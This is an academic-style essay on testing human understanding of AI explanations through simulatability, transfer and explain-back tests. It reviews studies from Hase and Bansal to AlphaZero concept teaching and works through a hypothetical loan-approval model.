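A tester has to compare predictions made before and after the explanation because people can predict a good deal without one. Someone who knows nothing about the lender's model will still guess that it refuses an applicant with an income of 20 and a debt of 60. If she gets 14 of 20 predictions right before the explanation and 15 after it, her final score is 75 per cent, but she has improved by only one answer. *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-Based xAI Systems* (Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues, 2024) criticizes an earlier study for not measuring what people could already guess, which meant that its results could not be credited to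 the explanations.

Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement in either test to the explanations. This claim seems too strong for the forward test, because the participants also study the examples a second time. A control group that studied them twice without explanations would show how much of the gain came from the second round of study.

The tester must also keep the explained cases out of the test, because an explanation of a decision usually reveals the decision. Anyone who has read "refused because the debt was too high" can say that the model refused that application. Hase and Bansal found three earlier studies that had tested people on the same cases they explained. The counterfactual version avoids this problem by asking about an altered input, but the explanation must not mention that alteration. The lender told our applicant that the model would have approved her application with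 a debt of 15, so a question about a debt of 15 tests only whether she read the letter.

Hase and Bansal also chose cases so that the model was right on half of them and wrong on the other half. Otherwise, a participant could predict an accurate model well by giving the correct answer herself. They made participants answer every question, because an explanation that covered only a few cases could look good if people skipped the rest.

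Doshi-Velez and Kim's original counterfactual test asked people to edit an input so that the output changed. Hase and Bansal thought prediction would be easier to test on a large scale, but *Rules or Weights?* (2026) uses the editing version. This version is harder to pass by guessing than a yes-or-no question, but a person can pass by making a very large change. For example, a rejected loan applicant who proposes cutting her debt to zero will pass the test, though she may know only that lenders dislike debt. Asking for the smallest change that works would solve this problem.

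### The first controlled experiment

Hase and Bansal tested 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. Some took part twice, for a total of 39 tests and 2,166 predictions. One neural network classified excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative, and another used personal records to classify people by whether they earned more than $50,000 a year.

Each participant saw one of five kinds of explanation. LIME lists the features that mattered most and gives each a weight. Anchor gives a condition under which the output will probably stay the same. The Prototype method shows a similar known case, and the Decision Boundary method shows a series of edits that would reverse the output. The Composite method combines all four.

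Before seeing explanations, participants correctly predicted about 63 per cent of the outputs for film reviews and 71 per cent for income. The table shows the change in accuracy afterwards, in percentage points, with the same predictions grouped first by subject and then by type of test.

| Explanation | Film reviews | Income | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
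| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Decision Boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Of these changes, only LIME's 11.3 points for income and the Prototype method's 9.5 points in the counterfactual test were statistically significant, each with a margin of error of about nine points. Among twenty comparisons, we would expect about one to reach significance by chance, so these two results are weak evidence. Hase and Bansal also urge caution because their margins are so wide. The experiment matters more for its design, which later researchers adopted, than for its ranking of the methods.

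A model classed the film review "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive. The altered version replaced "sucks" with "bothers" but kept "funny" and "moment". Participants got three of six predictions right before seeing LIME or Prototype explanations, and five of six afterwards. LIME had identified "funny" and "moment" as the words that made the original review positive, so a reader could work out that the model would still class the altered version as positive.

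### Generality and precision

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) tested the explanations that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now long superseded, gave for their own answers. In one example, GPT-4 answered that a bacon sandwich was hard to get in Casablanca, because Morocco is a mostly Muslim country where people don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect it to answer that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it gave the opposite answer. Although factually sound, the explanation misled people about GPT-4's next answer.

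Chen and colleagues describe what a reader learns as a function that takes an altered input and returns either a predicted output or the symbol ⊥, which means that she can't tell. An input is unsimulatable if the explanation, together with common knowledge, doesn't imply any particular output for it. They then define two measures, both of which leave out unsimulatable inputs:

precision = the share of the remaining inputs on which the reader's prediction matches the model's output

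generality = 1 − the average similarity between pairs of the remaining inputs

For the loan model, suppose the similarity of two applications is the share of the three factors on which they agree. The lender's explanation settles only questions about debt. Altered applications that differ only in debt have the same income and time in the job, so their similarity is 2/3 and the explanation's generality is 1/3. The full rule also settles questions about the other two factors. If the tester makes three altered applications, each with a different factor changed, any two agree on only one factor, and the generality rises to 2/3. Both explanations have perfect precision, so a tester who reported only precision would rate them equally.

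On yes-or-no questions that required general knowledge, human readers' predictions matched the model's answers about 77 per cent of the time for GPT-3.5 and 81 to 84 per cent for GPT-4. On a second task, in which the models judged which of two replies people would prefer, predictions matched 85 to 93 per cent of the time, but GPT-4 made them instead of human readers. Predictions based on more general explanations were neither more nor less accurate.

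Guessing would give 50 per cent in both tasks, so explanations that mislead readers on about one question in five are not very good. It is also unclear how much of the accuracy came from the explanations. Hong and Roth (2026) point out in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* that Chen and colleagues ran the test only with explanations, so they had no baseline.

These measures require a definite output to predict, but nobody can guess the exact words of a summary a model will write. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) therefore checks whether the output contains the pieces of information that the explanation led the reader to expect. An explanation such as "The summary should include the key event" is more general than one that mentions the opening of the Paris Olympics, because it applies to many more documents.

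### Mistakes by the reader and faults in the explanation

Suppose our applicant has read the lender's letter and predicts approval for someone with an income of 50, a debt of 12 and one year in the job. She is wrong, but the letter never mentioned the two-year requirement. If she had predicted approval for someone with a debt of 17 and five years in the job, the mistake would have been her own, because the letter implies that 17 is still too high.

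An explanation can also fail by being false. The lender's simplified rule wrongly implies that the model will approve the applicant with one year in the job. A reader who follows the rule has no reason to doubt that prediction, whereas a careful reader of the letter could notice that it doesn't contain enough information to predict the decision.

Hase and Bansal require people to answer every question, which treats all these errors alike. Chen and colleagues remove unsimulatable inputs, which is fairer to the reader but hides how much the explanation left out. It would be better to let people answer "can't tell" and to count separately how many questions the explanation settles, how often the model does what the explanation implies, and how often the reader draws the right conclusion. Suppose the letter settles 12 of 20 questions, the model does what the letter implies in all 12, and the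 reader draws the right conclusion in 11. She then guesses on the other eight and gets four right. Her total of 15 out of 20 doesn't show that she drew one wrong conclusion and that the letter left eight questions open.

People can disagree about which questions an explanation settles. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a model's output states that monkeys don't outlive humans, because monkeys live about 20 years and humans about 80. Some of their annotators thought this showed that the model would also compare lifespans when asked whether turtles outlive sharks. Others thought the explanation didn't settle that question, because it gives no lifespan for either animal.

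Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, separated the two kinds of failure by controlling how accurate the explanation was. They showed 200 people line graphs in which random ups and downs disguised a short peak or valley. A simulated AI put graphs with a peak in one class and graphs with a valley in another. The explanation was a coloured band marking the part of the graph the decision depended on, and the researchers varied its accuracy by shifting it sideways by different amounts. Participants practised on 20 graphs with feedback and then predicted the AI's decisions on 20 more. The band also appeared on the test graphs, but it didn't give away the answers because it showed only where to look.

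| Overlap between the band and the right part of the graph | Average accuracy | People who named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would give 50 per cent. When the overlap was 70 per cent or less, the band was so misplaced that even the best participants scored no higher than 75 per cent. When the band was in exactly the right place, some people did very well, but others did no better than chance. Those low scores may be due partly to the explanation and not just to the readers, because even a perfectly placed band did not show them that they should look for peaks and valleys.

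### Predicting without understanding

A participant can do well at forward simulation without understanding why the model behaves as it does, because the task requires only a reliable cue. A barometer is such a cue for storms. Its needle falls before a storm, though pushing the needle down doesn't cause one, and a person who checks it every morning can predict storms well without any idea why they happen.

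Suppose a debt charity helps people with heavy debts to apply for loans, and prints its logo on their forms. In a test of 20 real applications, the model happens to refuse everyone whose form has the logo and nobody else. A reader who looks only at the logo will predict all 20 decisions correctly, although the logo has no effect on the model.

A cue that does affect the decision can mislead testers as well. Take ten applicants who all have an income of 50 and five years in the job, with debts of 3, 6, 9, 12, 14, 16, 17, 20, 24 and 30. The model approves the first five and refuses the rest. A reader who knows the true rule scores 10, and so does one who uses the shortcut "refuse above a debt of 15". Now replace the applicants with debts of 3, 6, 24 and 30 with these four:

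| Income | Debt | Shortcut | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 12 | approve | refuse (40 − 24 = 16) |
| 30 | 8 | approve | refuse (30 − 16 = 14) |
| 70 | 22 | refuse | approve (70 − 44 = 26) |
| 90 | 30 | refuse | approve (90 − 60 = 30) |

The reader with the true rule still scores 10, but the one with the shortcut scores 6. That is close to the average of 5 from guessing, but it understates what she knows, because she can place the limit exactly at an income of 50. Reporting her results separately for each income would show that she was right about all six applicants at 50 and wrong about all the others.

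Baer and colleagues found signs that people can predict an AI's decisions without understanding them. After the test, they asked participants what pattern the AI used, and some who had accurately predicted its decisions described the wrong pattern. These participants may have relied on a cue that usually went with the real pattern. Or they may have recognized the pattern but been unable to put it into words, like the adviser who can fix loan applications but can't explain them.

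Forward simulation measures the ability to predict a model's behavior in the kinds of cases tested. None of the main accounts of understanding treats that ability as enough for understanding, but it is useful evidence if the cases are varied and the tester has removed obvious cues.

### The case for asking about changes

In *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, Weld and Bansal (2018; Gagan Bansal, not Hase's co-author Mohit Bansal) argue that answering what-if questions is a better standard than predicting outputs. They reason that explaining an event means saying something about its causes, and that we best understand that one thing caused another by imagining a case where the first was absent and the second didn't happen. They conclude that a model is intelligible to the degree that people can predict how changing a feature would change the output, and can reliably alter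 how the model responds to that feature.

One of their examples is a model that estimates the tone of a passage by adding up weights for thousands of words. Few people could do the whole sum in their heads, but anyone can look up the weight of a single word and say how removing it would affect the total.

Weld and Bansal also remark that anyone who can simulate a model can predict the effect of a change, but not the other way round. Someone who can predict the output for every possible input can do this, because she can predict the output both before and after the change. But someone who passes a forward test may not be able to, because the test covers only a sample of inputs. The reader who relies on the charity's logo gets all 20 applications right, but she will wrongly predict approval if we ask what the model would decide about the same applicant on a plain form.

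Counterfactual simulation is therefore closer to the what-if accounts of Woodward and of Kuorikoski and Ylikoski. But it exposes a false cue only if the tester changes the cue without changing the real cause. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) took its altered inputs from real records that differed from the original in at most two features. This avoids absurd cases, such as medically impossible patients. But if the logo and a heavy debt nearly always occur together in real records, they will usually change together, and the reader who relies on the logo will keep getting the right answers.

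### Two models that make the same decisions

Suppose a second lender's program first calculates a debt limit of (income − 20)/2 for each applicant. It then refuses anyone whose debt is above the limit or who has been in their job for less than two years. Our applicant's limit is (50 − 20)/2 = 15, so this program refuses her too. The two programs make the same decision about every possible applicant, because a debt is within the limit exactly when income minus twice the debt is at least 20.

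The first program combines income and debt into a margin, while the second calculates a limit from income alone and then compares the debt with it. Their causal maps would differ, since debt affects the margin but not the limit. Questions about inputs and outputs can't reveal whether a person knows which program the lender uses, because the right answers are always the same for both programs.

To find out, a tester has to ask about the inside of the program. For example, she could ask what would happen if an employee replaced the applicant's limit with 20 just before the program compared her debt with it. The second program would approve the applicant, since her debt is 18, but the first has no limit to replace. The what-if account of understanding covers this question because it is a what-if question, but counterfactual simulation as researchers practise it does not.

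Mindlin and colleagues call this the difference between functional understanding, which lets a person operate a system, and structural understanding, which concerns how the system works. They measured functional understanding because that is generally easier.

An applicant needs only functional understanding, since either description of the program tells her how much debt to pay off, but a developer may need more. If the second program started rounding limits down to whole numbers, an applicant with an income of 51 would have a limit of 15 instead of 15.5, and the program would wrongly refuse her if her debt were 15.4. A developer who thought the program calculated a margin would look for the fault in a step that the program doesn't have.

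### Ratings and confidence

Asking people whether an explanation helped them would be much easier than testing their predictions. Hase and Bansal did both, having participants rate each explanation from 1 to 7 on whether it showed them why the system "thought what it did". Higher ratings did not predict correct answers. For the film reviews, an increase in rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points, and the range for income was similar. Hase and Bansal acknowledge that these ranges are also compatible with a modest relationship. The Composite explanations were among the highest rated but produced no clear improvement in accuracy.

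Chen and colleagues asked people to rate how plausible each explanation was, and compared the ratings with the explanation's precision. The correlation was about 0.01. The raters agreed with one another much more closely (0.39), so careless rating can't explain the result. Training language models to give explanations that people like may therefore do nothing to make the models more predictable.

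Baer and colleagues found that self-reported ratings correlated with accuracy when the coloured band was in exactly the right place, but not when it was misplaced. This is little help in practice, because users usually can't check whether an explanation is correct, so they can't tell when to trust their sense of having understood.

Mindlin and colleagues found the opposite mismatch. People who could choose questions to ask about a model later predicted it better than people who read the same information in a report, but they didn't rate their own understanding any higher. One weakness is that the study excluded participants who justified their final predictions by an attribute that had no effect on the model. The researchers meant this as an attention check, but it may also have removed people who had paid attention and misunderstood.

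Hong and Roth asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to altered questions, first without its explanations and then with them. Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but accuracy rose only from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent. One participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, inferred that the model would call police work dangerous, and abandoned a correct prediction. Another noticed that an explanation applied only "if all conditions align" and that the new question had changed a condition, so she couldn't tell what the model would say. A reader of the lender's letter would have the same problem predicting a decision about someone with one year in the job.

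### When language models make the predictions

Many recent studies replace the human participants with language models, which are cheaper and can answer thousands of questions. *ConSim* (2025) follows the usual procedure with a language model as the participant. This participant reads a description of the task, studies examples with or without explanations, and predicts another model's outputs for new cases.

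Explanations seem to help language models more than they help people. Mayne and colleagues tested the explanations that 18 language models gave of their own answers, using 7,000 pairs of original and altered questions. They measured the share of the possible improvement that the explanations achieved:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

For instance, if accuracy rises from 70 to 79 per cent, the gain is 9 of a possible 30 points, for a score of 30 per cent. The 18 models scored between 11 and 37 per cent, meaning accuracy rose by 4 to 11 points. Models' explanations of their own answers also helped more than other models' explanations of the same answers, even when the other models were stronger.

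Between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations were so misleading that all five predicting models got the answer wrong. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving so that it killed four women. It let the car continue and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, although a reader who believed its explanation would have predicted that it would let the car continue again.

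The benefit also depends on the kind of question. Mayne and colleagues used simple yes-or-no decisions, mostly based on tables of data. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) looked at language models' mistakes and odd behaviour on open-ended prompts, and found that the models' ordinary explanations did not help any of five predicting models. Training the models to explain themselves helped the weaker predictors but hurt the stronger ones, because the trained models made confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

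We can't assume that explanations help people as much as they help language models. In Hong and Roth's study, explanations raised a weaker language model's accuracy by about 30 percentage points, a stronger one's by about 15, and people's by 2. The figures aren't strictly comparable, since the people saw only GPT-4's explanations. But on the questions that both answered, the language model and the people made the same prediction only about 60 per cent of the time, even though the only possible answers were yes and no. Chen and colleagues had earlier found that GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another. Their judges had the narrower task of deciding what an explanation implied, which may account for some of the difference.

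A language model may also do well without using the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026), by Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, the predicting models often scored above 70 per cent when they saw only a description of the task and the names of the possible answers. The test contained equal numbers of cases that the explained model had got right and wrong, so always giving the correct answer would have scored 50 per cent. The predicting models must have shared many of the explained model's mistakes. In one comparison, the explained model had to identify people's professions. One explanation associated "dentist" with words like "dentistry" and "teeth", while another offered "scholarship" and "professor" as evidence against "dentist". Both explanations led to the same average score, 71.2 per cent.

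*ConSim* tries to prevent this by replacing the names of the answers with labels such as "Class 1", so that the predictor has to work out what each label means from the examples and explanations. Poché and colleagues showed that this creates another shortcut. They wrote worthless explanations that only gave away the hidden names, for example by linking one label to the word "surgeon", and these scored higher than explanations from every genuine method. They recommend including such explanations in any test with hidden names, to check what raises the scores. They also recommend using more cases in which the explained model is wrong.

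## Solving new problems: transfer tests

When a person predicts a lender's decisions, she answers questions about the model the explanation described. In a transfer test, she has to apply what she learned to a problem the explanation did not cover, such as another lender's model. Hills's account implies that someone who understands can do this in similar cases, and de Regt's implies that scientists who understand a theory can use it beyond the example through which they learned it. Speith and colleagues mention experiments in which the psychologists Williams and Lombrozo treated people's ability to generalize as a measure of understanding.

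Research on learners who explain material to themselves suggests that transfer problems detect something that simpler questions miss. Lombrozo reports in *The structure and function of explanations* that explaining in this way can improve memory for facts and procedures, but that it helps most, and most reliably, with problems that go beyond the material. In one experiment, third- and fifth-grade children practised sums such as 7 + 3 + 4 = 7 + __. Those prompted to explain the sums to themselves were more likely to solve later problems that involved subtraction.

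### How similar is "similar"?

Hills doesn't say how similar the cases have to be, and the other accounts of understanding don't settle it either. Our refused applicant had an income of 50 and a debt of 18. The model approves someone with the same debt and a slightly higher income of 56. Someone with an income of 100 and a debt of 43 has very different figures from hers but the same margin (100 − 86 = 14), and the model refuses him for the same reason.

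People who can explain why something has a property seem to use that explanation, rather than general resemblance, to judge what else has it. Lombrozo describes an experiment in which people learned that herring and tuna had a disease, then judged which other animals might have it. Novices thought wolffish more likely to have it than dolphins, because wolffish are more like tuna. Fishing experts could work out that tuna might catch the disease by eating infected herring, so they judged that dolphins, which also eat herring, might have it too. Rehder found a similar effect with invented categories. Without an explanation, people relied on how many features two things shared. When he told them which feature caused the property, they looked for that feature, and overall similarity hardly mattered.

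This suggests counting a case as similar if the same reason applies to it. The rule works well for excluding unfair questions, but it leaves open how generally to state the reason. "Her debt was too high for her income" applies only to loans, while "The points against her outweighed the points in her favour" also applies to job interviews and parole hearings. It would be harsh to conclude that an applicant doesn't understand why she was refused a loan just because she can't predict a parole board's decision.

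### Near and far transfer

Psychologists call transfer near when the new problem closely resembles the old one and far when it doesn't. After a century of research, they still disagree about whether far transfer happens. *Efficiency and Innovation in Transfer* reports that some scholars think evidence of transfer is very hard to find, others think transfer is everywhere if we know where to look, and others consider the concept unworkable. Dinsmore and colleagues (2014) cite a review of educational research from 2003 to 2009 that found many researchers who studied transfer never defined it.

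In *When and where do we apply what we learn*, Barnett and Ceci (2002) blame the stalemate on researchers who compared "apples and oranges". They propose nine dimensions for describing any case of transfer. Six concern the context, and the table applies them to a reader who has learned the first lender's rule.

| Dimension | Nearer | Farther |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge domain | Another lender's loans | A hospital's rule for admitting patients |
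| Physical context | The room where she read the explanation | Her kitchen |
| Time | Ten minutes later | A year later |
| Function | Another task in the same experiment | A real application for a loan |
| Social context | Alone, as before | Together with her husband |
| Modality | Another written question | A conversation by telephone |

The other three dimensions concern what she transfers. The first is whether she learned a fixed procedure or a general principle. The second is whether the tester looks for greater speed, greater accuracy or a better approach. The third is how much the task relies on her memory. If the tester tells her to use the first lender's rule, she only has to carry it out, but otherwise she also has to recall it and recognize that it is relevant.

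Barnett and Ceci conclude that looking for a single figure for how much far transfer occurs is a mistake. Their dimensions make a claim about transfer much more exact, but they don't combine into one measure of distance. For example, nobody can say whether a test on a hospital's rule ten minutes later is farther than a test on another lender's rule a year later. A tester should therefore report where a test falls on each dimension instead of just calling it near or far.

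### The fortress and the tumour

The best-known transfer experiments use a problem devised by the psychologist Karl Duncker. A doctor must use rays to destroy a patient's inoperable stomach tumour without destroying healthy tissue. Rays strong enough to destroy the tumour would also destroy the tissue they pass through, while weak rays would harm neither. One good answer is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions at once, so that they are strong only where they meet. Only two of Duncker's 42 participants found this answer, both with prompting.

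Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, gave people a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Many roads lead to it, but all have mines that a large force would set off. The general divides his army into small groups, which take different roads and reach the fortress together. In a second version of the story, he finds a road without mines, and in a third, he digs a tunnel. The first experiment had forty undergraduates. Ten read each version, and ten read no story. The researchers told those who had read a story to try using it as a hint for the tumour problem. The table gives the percentage of each group that proposed each kind of solution.

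| Story | Weak rays from several directions | Rays through an open passage, such as the throat | An operation to clear a path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small groups | 100 | 10 | 30 |
| Road without mines | 10 | 70 | 50 |
| Tunnel | 20 | 30 | 80 |
| No story | 0 | 20 | 50 |

Participants clearly drew on the stories, but the perfect score in the first row overstates how well they did. The experimenter reminded anyone who was slow to find the matching solution to use the story, and counted every suggestion, including ones the participant later rejected. In a second experiment using written booklets, 76 per cent of the people who read about the small groups found the matching solution, according to a summary by Davies (2003).

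Eight of the ten people who read the tunnel story suggested some kind of operation, although the problem rules operations out. They had successfully carried an idea from one problem to another, but the idea didn't fit, which is a reason to interpret transfer scores with caution.

In later experiments, Gick and Holyoak gave some participants the story without mentioning that it was relevant, and far fewer people used it. *Problem-Solving by Analogy*, a textbook chapter, reports that across this line of research, about 10 per cent of people solved the tumour problem unaided, 30 per cent after reading the story, and between 75 and 92 per cent when they were also told to use it. On Barnett and Ceci's dimensions, the problem was far from the story in subject but close to it in nearly every other way, and most people still didn't make the connection unprompted.

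### Failing to understand or failing to notice

Gick and Holyoak distinguish three ways in which someone who has read a helpful story may fail to use it. She may be unable to apply it even when she tries, unable to recall it, or able to do both but not notice that it is relevant. Comparing people with and without a hint that the story is relevant helps to separate these failures, because the hint doesn't include how to apply the story. Novick and Holyoak (1991) describe this comparison as a common way to study how people retrieve what they know.

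If the two groups were otherwise alike, at least 45 per cent of people (75 minus 30) could have solved the problem with the story but didn't think to use it. That is most of the people who failed without a hint. Bauernschmidt, in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*, repeated the comparison and again found that the hint helped significantly. She suggests that using an old story to solve a new problem is like remembering to carry out an intention, such as posting a letter when passing a postbox, which people can forget to do even though they know how.

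Noticing may still depend partly on how well a person has understood the story. One reader might take it to be about a general and some mines, while another sees an example of splitting up a force that would do damage if it all went the same way. The second reader seems more likely to think of the story when she meets the tumour problem. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) followed up earlier work in which people read two stories with the same kind of solution. They suggest that comparing examples can give people a general rule, which they apply more successfully than either example and which may also make the examples easier to recall.

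However, noticing also depends on things that have little to do with understanding, such as context and order. In another experiment with the tumour problem, people who received it six minutes after the stories made weak use of the stories if the context was the same and no use of them if it was different. Participants usually see the solution before the problem. Christensen and Schunn (2005) instead let people get stuck on puzzles and then come across helpful clues, and the people used the clues without being told to. An applicant who has just been refused a loan is in a similar position, so she may notice the relevance of an explanation she would have ignored a month earlier.

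Missing the connection therefore doesn't show that someone failed to understand the story. Hills requires her six abilities only in the right sort of circumstances, and these could reasonably include knowing that the story is relevant. But someone who never thinks of an explanation when she needs it gets little benefit from understanding it. A tester can set the problem first without a hint and then with one. The score with the hint is the better measure of understanding, and the difference between the scores shows how much the person knew but didn't think to use.

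### A second lender

Suppose a second lender ignores time in the job and approves a loan if income minus three times the debt is at least 10. A tester keeps this rule secret but describes two applicants who only just qualified. One had an income of 40 and a debt of 10, and the other had an income of 70 and a debt of 20.

A reader who has grasped the form of the first lender's rule knows that a lender can subtract some multiple of the debt from the income and require the result to reach some minimum. If she calls the multiple *k* and the minimum *m*, she can write

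40 − 10*k* = *m*

70 − 20*k* = *m*

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives 30 − 10*k* = 0, so *k* is 3 and *m* is 10. She can also find *k* without algebra. The second applicant owed 10 more and needed 30 more in income to make up for it, so each unit of debt cancels three units of income.

A reader who thinks that lenders refuse debts above some limit can't recover the rule. The first applicant's case suggests a limit of 10 and the second's a limit of 20. If she settles on 20, she will wrongly predict approval for someone with an income of 60 and a debt of 20 (60 − 60 = 0).

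The reader who believes that the first lender requires income minus debt to be at least 35 is wrong about how much debt counts, but she knows that income can make up for debt. If she realizes that another lender might count debt more heavily, she can work out the second rule exactly, and will pass this test after failing questions about the first lender. If she assumes that debt always counts once, she gets a minimum of 30 from one applicant and 50 from the other, and can't work out the rule. The transfer test therefore shows whether she has grasped the kind of rule that lenders use, even if she has the numbers wrong.

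Strictly speaking, two applicants aren't enough to establish the rule. A lender that subtracted a tenth of the square of the debt from income and required at least 30 would also have barely approved both of them (40 − 10 = 30 and 70 − 40 = 30). But at a debt of 30, that lender would require an income of 120, while the second lender's actual rule requires 100. The reader has to assume that the second lender's rule has the same form as the first lender's. The tester should tell her this at some point to be fair, but should first see how she does without it, because it is also a hint.

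### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

AlphaZero is a program that learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) tested whether four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, could learn something from AlphaZero that people didn't already know.

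The researchers first had to find something to teach. They assumed that a concept corresponds to a list of numbers, *v*, that picks out a pattern in the activity of AlphaZero's neural network. To find one, they compared a line of play that AlphaZero preferred with a worse line that it had considered, and looked for the *v* with the smallest total size such that

*v* · *z*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ at every step

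Here *z*⁺ is the network's activity in the preferred line and *z*⁻ its activity in the worse one. The dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding up the results, so the condition says that the pattern is at least as strong in the preferred line. (For plans that avoid something, the inequality is reversed.)

They then discarded most of the candidates, keeping a concept only if an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero could learn it from examples and use it in new positions, and if it matched patterns in AlphaZero's games better than patterns in human games.

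In the test, each grandmaster first tried to find the best move in a set of puzzles, four for each of three or four concepts. He then studied the same puzzles with the continuations AlphaZero had calculated. Finally, he tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers never explained a concept in words or told him which puzzles belonged together, so he had to notice when an idea applied. They counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

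| Grandmaster | Before | After | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 |

(Schut and colleagues give the fourth grandmaster's gain as 6 points, but the counts imply 9.)

Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and describe it as statistically significant. The standard error looks too small, because such a mix of rises and falls implies at least 0.3 across the 13 concepts. They call the study only a proof of concept, since it had four participants and the new puzzles may have differed in difficulty from the old ones.

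The grandmasters may also have learned something less specific than the concepts. After seeing a dozen surprising solutions, a player might just start looking for surprising moves. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility but think it is less likely with players at this level, who already look for unobvious ideas. Their experiment with the weaker version of AlphaZero guarded against it better, because they also trained that version on random positions from AlphaZero's games and found that it learned the concepts more slowly. A comparable test for people would give some grandmasters puzzles based on one concept and test them on another.

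Even if the concepts improved the grandmasters' moves, the grandmasters may not have grasped the reasons for those moves. In one puzzle from the first phase, a grandmaster moved his bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moved it to g5 and retreated to e3 only after Black advanced a pawn to drive it away. The pawn's advance left Black's king exposed, so White could safely sacrifice its queen a few moves later. If the pawn had not advanced, the same sacrifice would have lost the game. Strong players know the general idea of provoking a weakness, so someone could choose g5 for that reason alone and get full marks without having seen the sacrifice. The tester could check by asking whether the sacrifice would still work if Black left the pawn where it was.

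The opposite mistake is also possible. The study's preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), reports that grandmasters sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move but chose a different one. They scored nothing for those puzzles, although they had at least considered the right idea.

### Prior skill, single cases and unstated reasons

A mathematics teacher who has never heard of the first lender might recover the second lender's rule by guessing that it is a simple formula. She would get full marks without learning anything from the explanation. The grandmasters also solved a quarter of their puzzles before seeing any of AlphaZero's solutions. A transfer test therefore needs a baseline as much as a simulatability test does. In Gick and Holyoak's first experiment, the baseline was the ten undergraduates who read no story.

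A low score is just as hard to interpret, because on Newman's view our applicant could understand why she was refused and lack only the skill to work out a rule from two strangers' finances. Speith and colleagues cite a similar distinction in the revised version of Bloom's taxonomy, a well-known ranking of educational goals, which places applying something one level above understanding it. The tester can make the problem easier by asking our applicant how much extra income the second applicant needed for each extra unit of debt. If she can answer that, she probably had trouble setting up the original problem.

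People can also solve a new problem without being able to say why their solution works. Gick and Holyoak point out that someone could replace the soldiers with rays and copy the general's plan without fully working out how the two problems correspond. In the chess study, even the researchers found it hard to say exactly what the puzzles for a given concept had in common. If a grandmaster developed a feel for such positions, Queloz and Beckmann would presumably count that as understanding, but Hills would not unless the grandmaster could also explain the moves in their own words. Schut and colleagues asked the grandmasters to describe their thinking in every phase but scored only their moves.

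## Explaining it back in one's own words

Schut and colleagues asked the grandmasters to describe their thinking but did not score the descriptions. In an explain-back test, a marker grades the person's own explanation. This is attractive because a correct prediction may come from a guess or a misleading cue, whereas an explanation shows what the person thinks the outcome depended on. But the test works only if people who understand something can put it into words.

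### Whether people can always say what they understand

In a case philosophers discuss, an experienced chicken-sexer can tell whether a newly hatched chick is male or female but can't say how she does it. It is fairly easy to accept that she knows a chick is male. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts her with someone who supposedly understands the American Civil War but can't explain it or describe how its parts relate to one another. It is much harder to accept that this person understands the war. Zagzebski concludes that understanding is tied to articulacy, the ability to put one's reasons into words, in a way that knowledge isn't always. Pritchard takes a similar view.

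In Zagzebski's comparison, the sorter can't give her grounds for believing that the chick is male, while the supposed expert can't say how the events of the Civil War depended on one another. A historian who has forgotten which letters and books convinced her can't give her grounds either, but she might still explain the war superbly. So the comparison suggests at most that people must be able to describe what they understand, not that they must be able to justify it. The example also favors Zagzebski's conclusion because people learn about the Civil War almost entirely through words. Her conclusion is less convincing for a mechanic who has learned about engines by working on them for thirty years.

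Grimm thinks that one can understand something without being able to put it into words, and supports this partly with research on young children and animals. On his account, understanding a system means being able to anticipate how a change in one part would affect the others, which doesn't obviously require language. For example, a toddler might discover that a toy plays music only while a certain block is on top of it. She can take the block off to stop the music long before she can explain why that works.

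In "Understanding without Explanation", Peter Lipton made the related argument that people who learn from a moving model understand what they have learned even if they cannot put it into an explanation. His example was Mars, which usually drifts eastwards against the stars but seems to go backwards for a couple of months about every two years. This happens when the earth, which moves faster on an inner orbit, overtakes it, much as a slower car seems to slip backwards when we pass it. Lipton wrote that he never properly understood this until he saw it in a planetarium. Khalifa replies that we should judge such understanding by how closely it matches what a person would gain from knowing a good explanation. Both could be right, since a visitor to the planetarium may understand less than an astronomer and still understand something.

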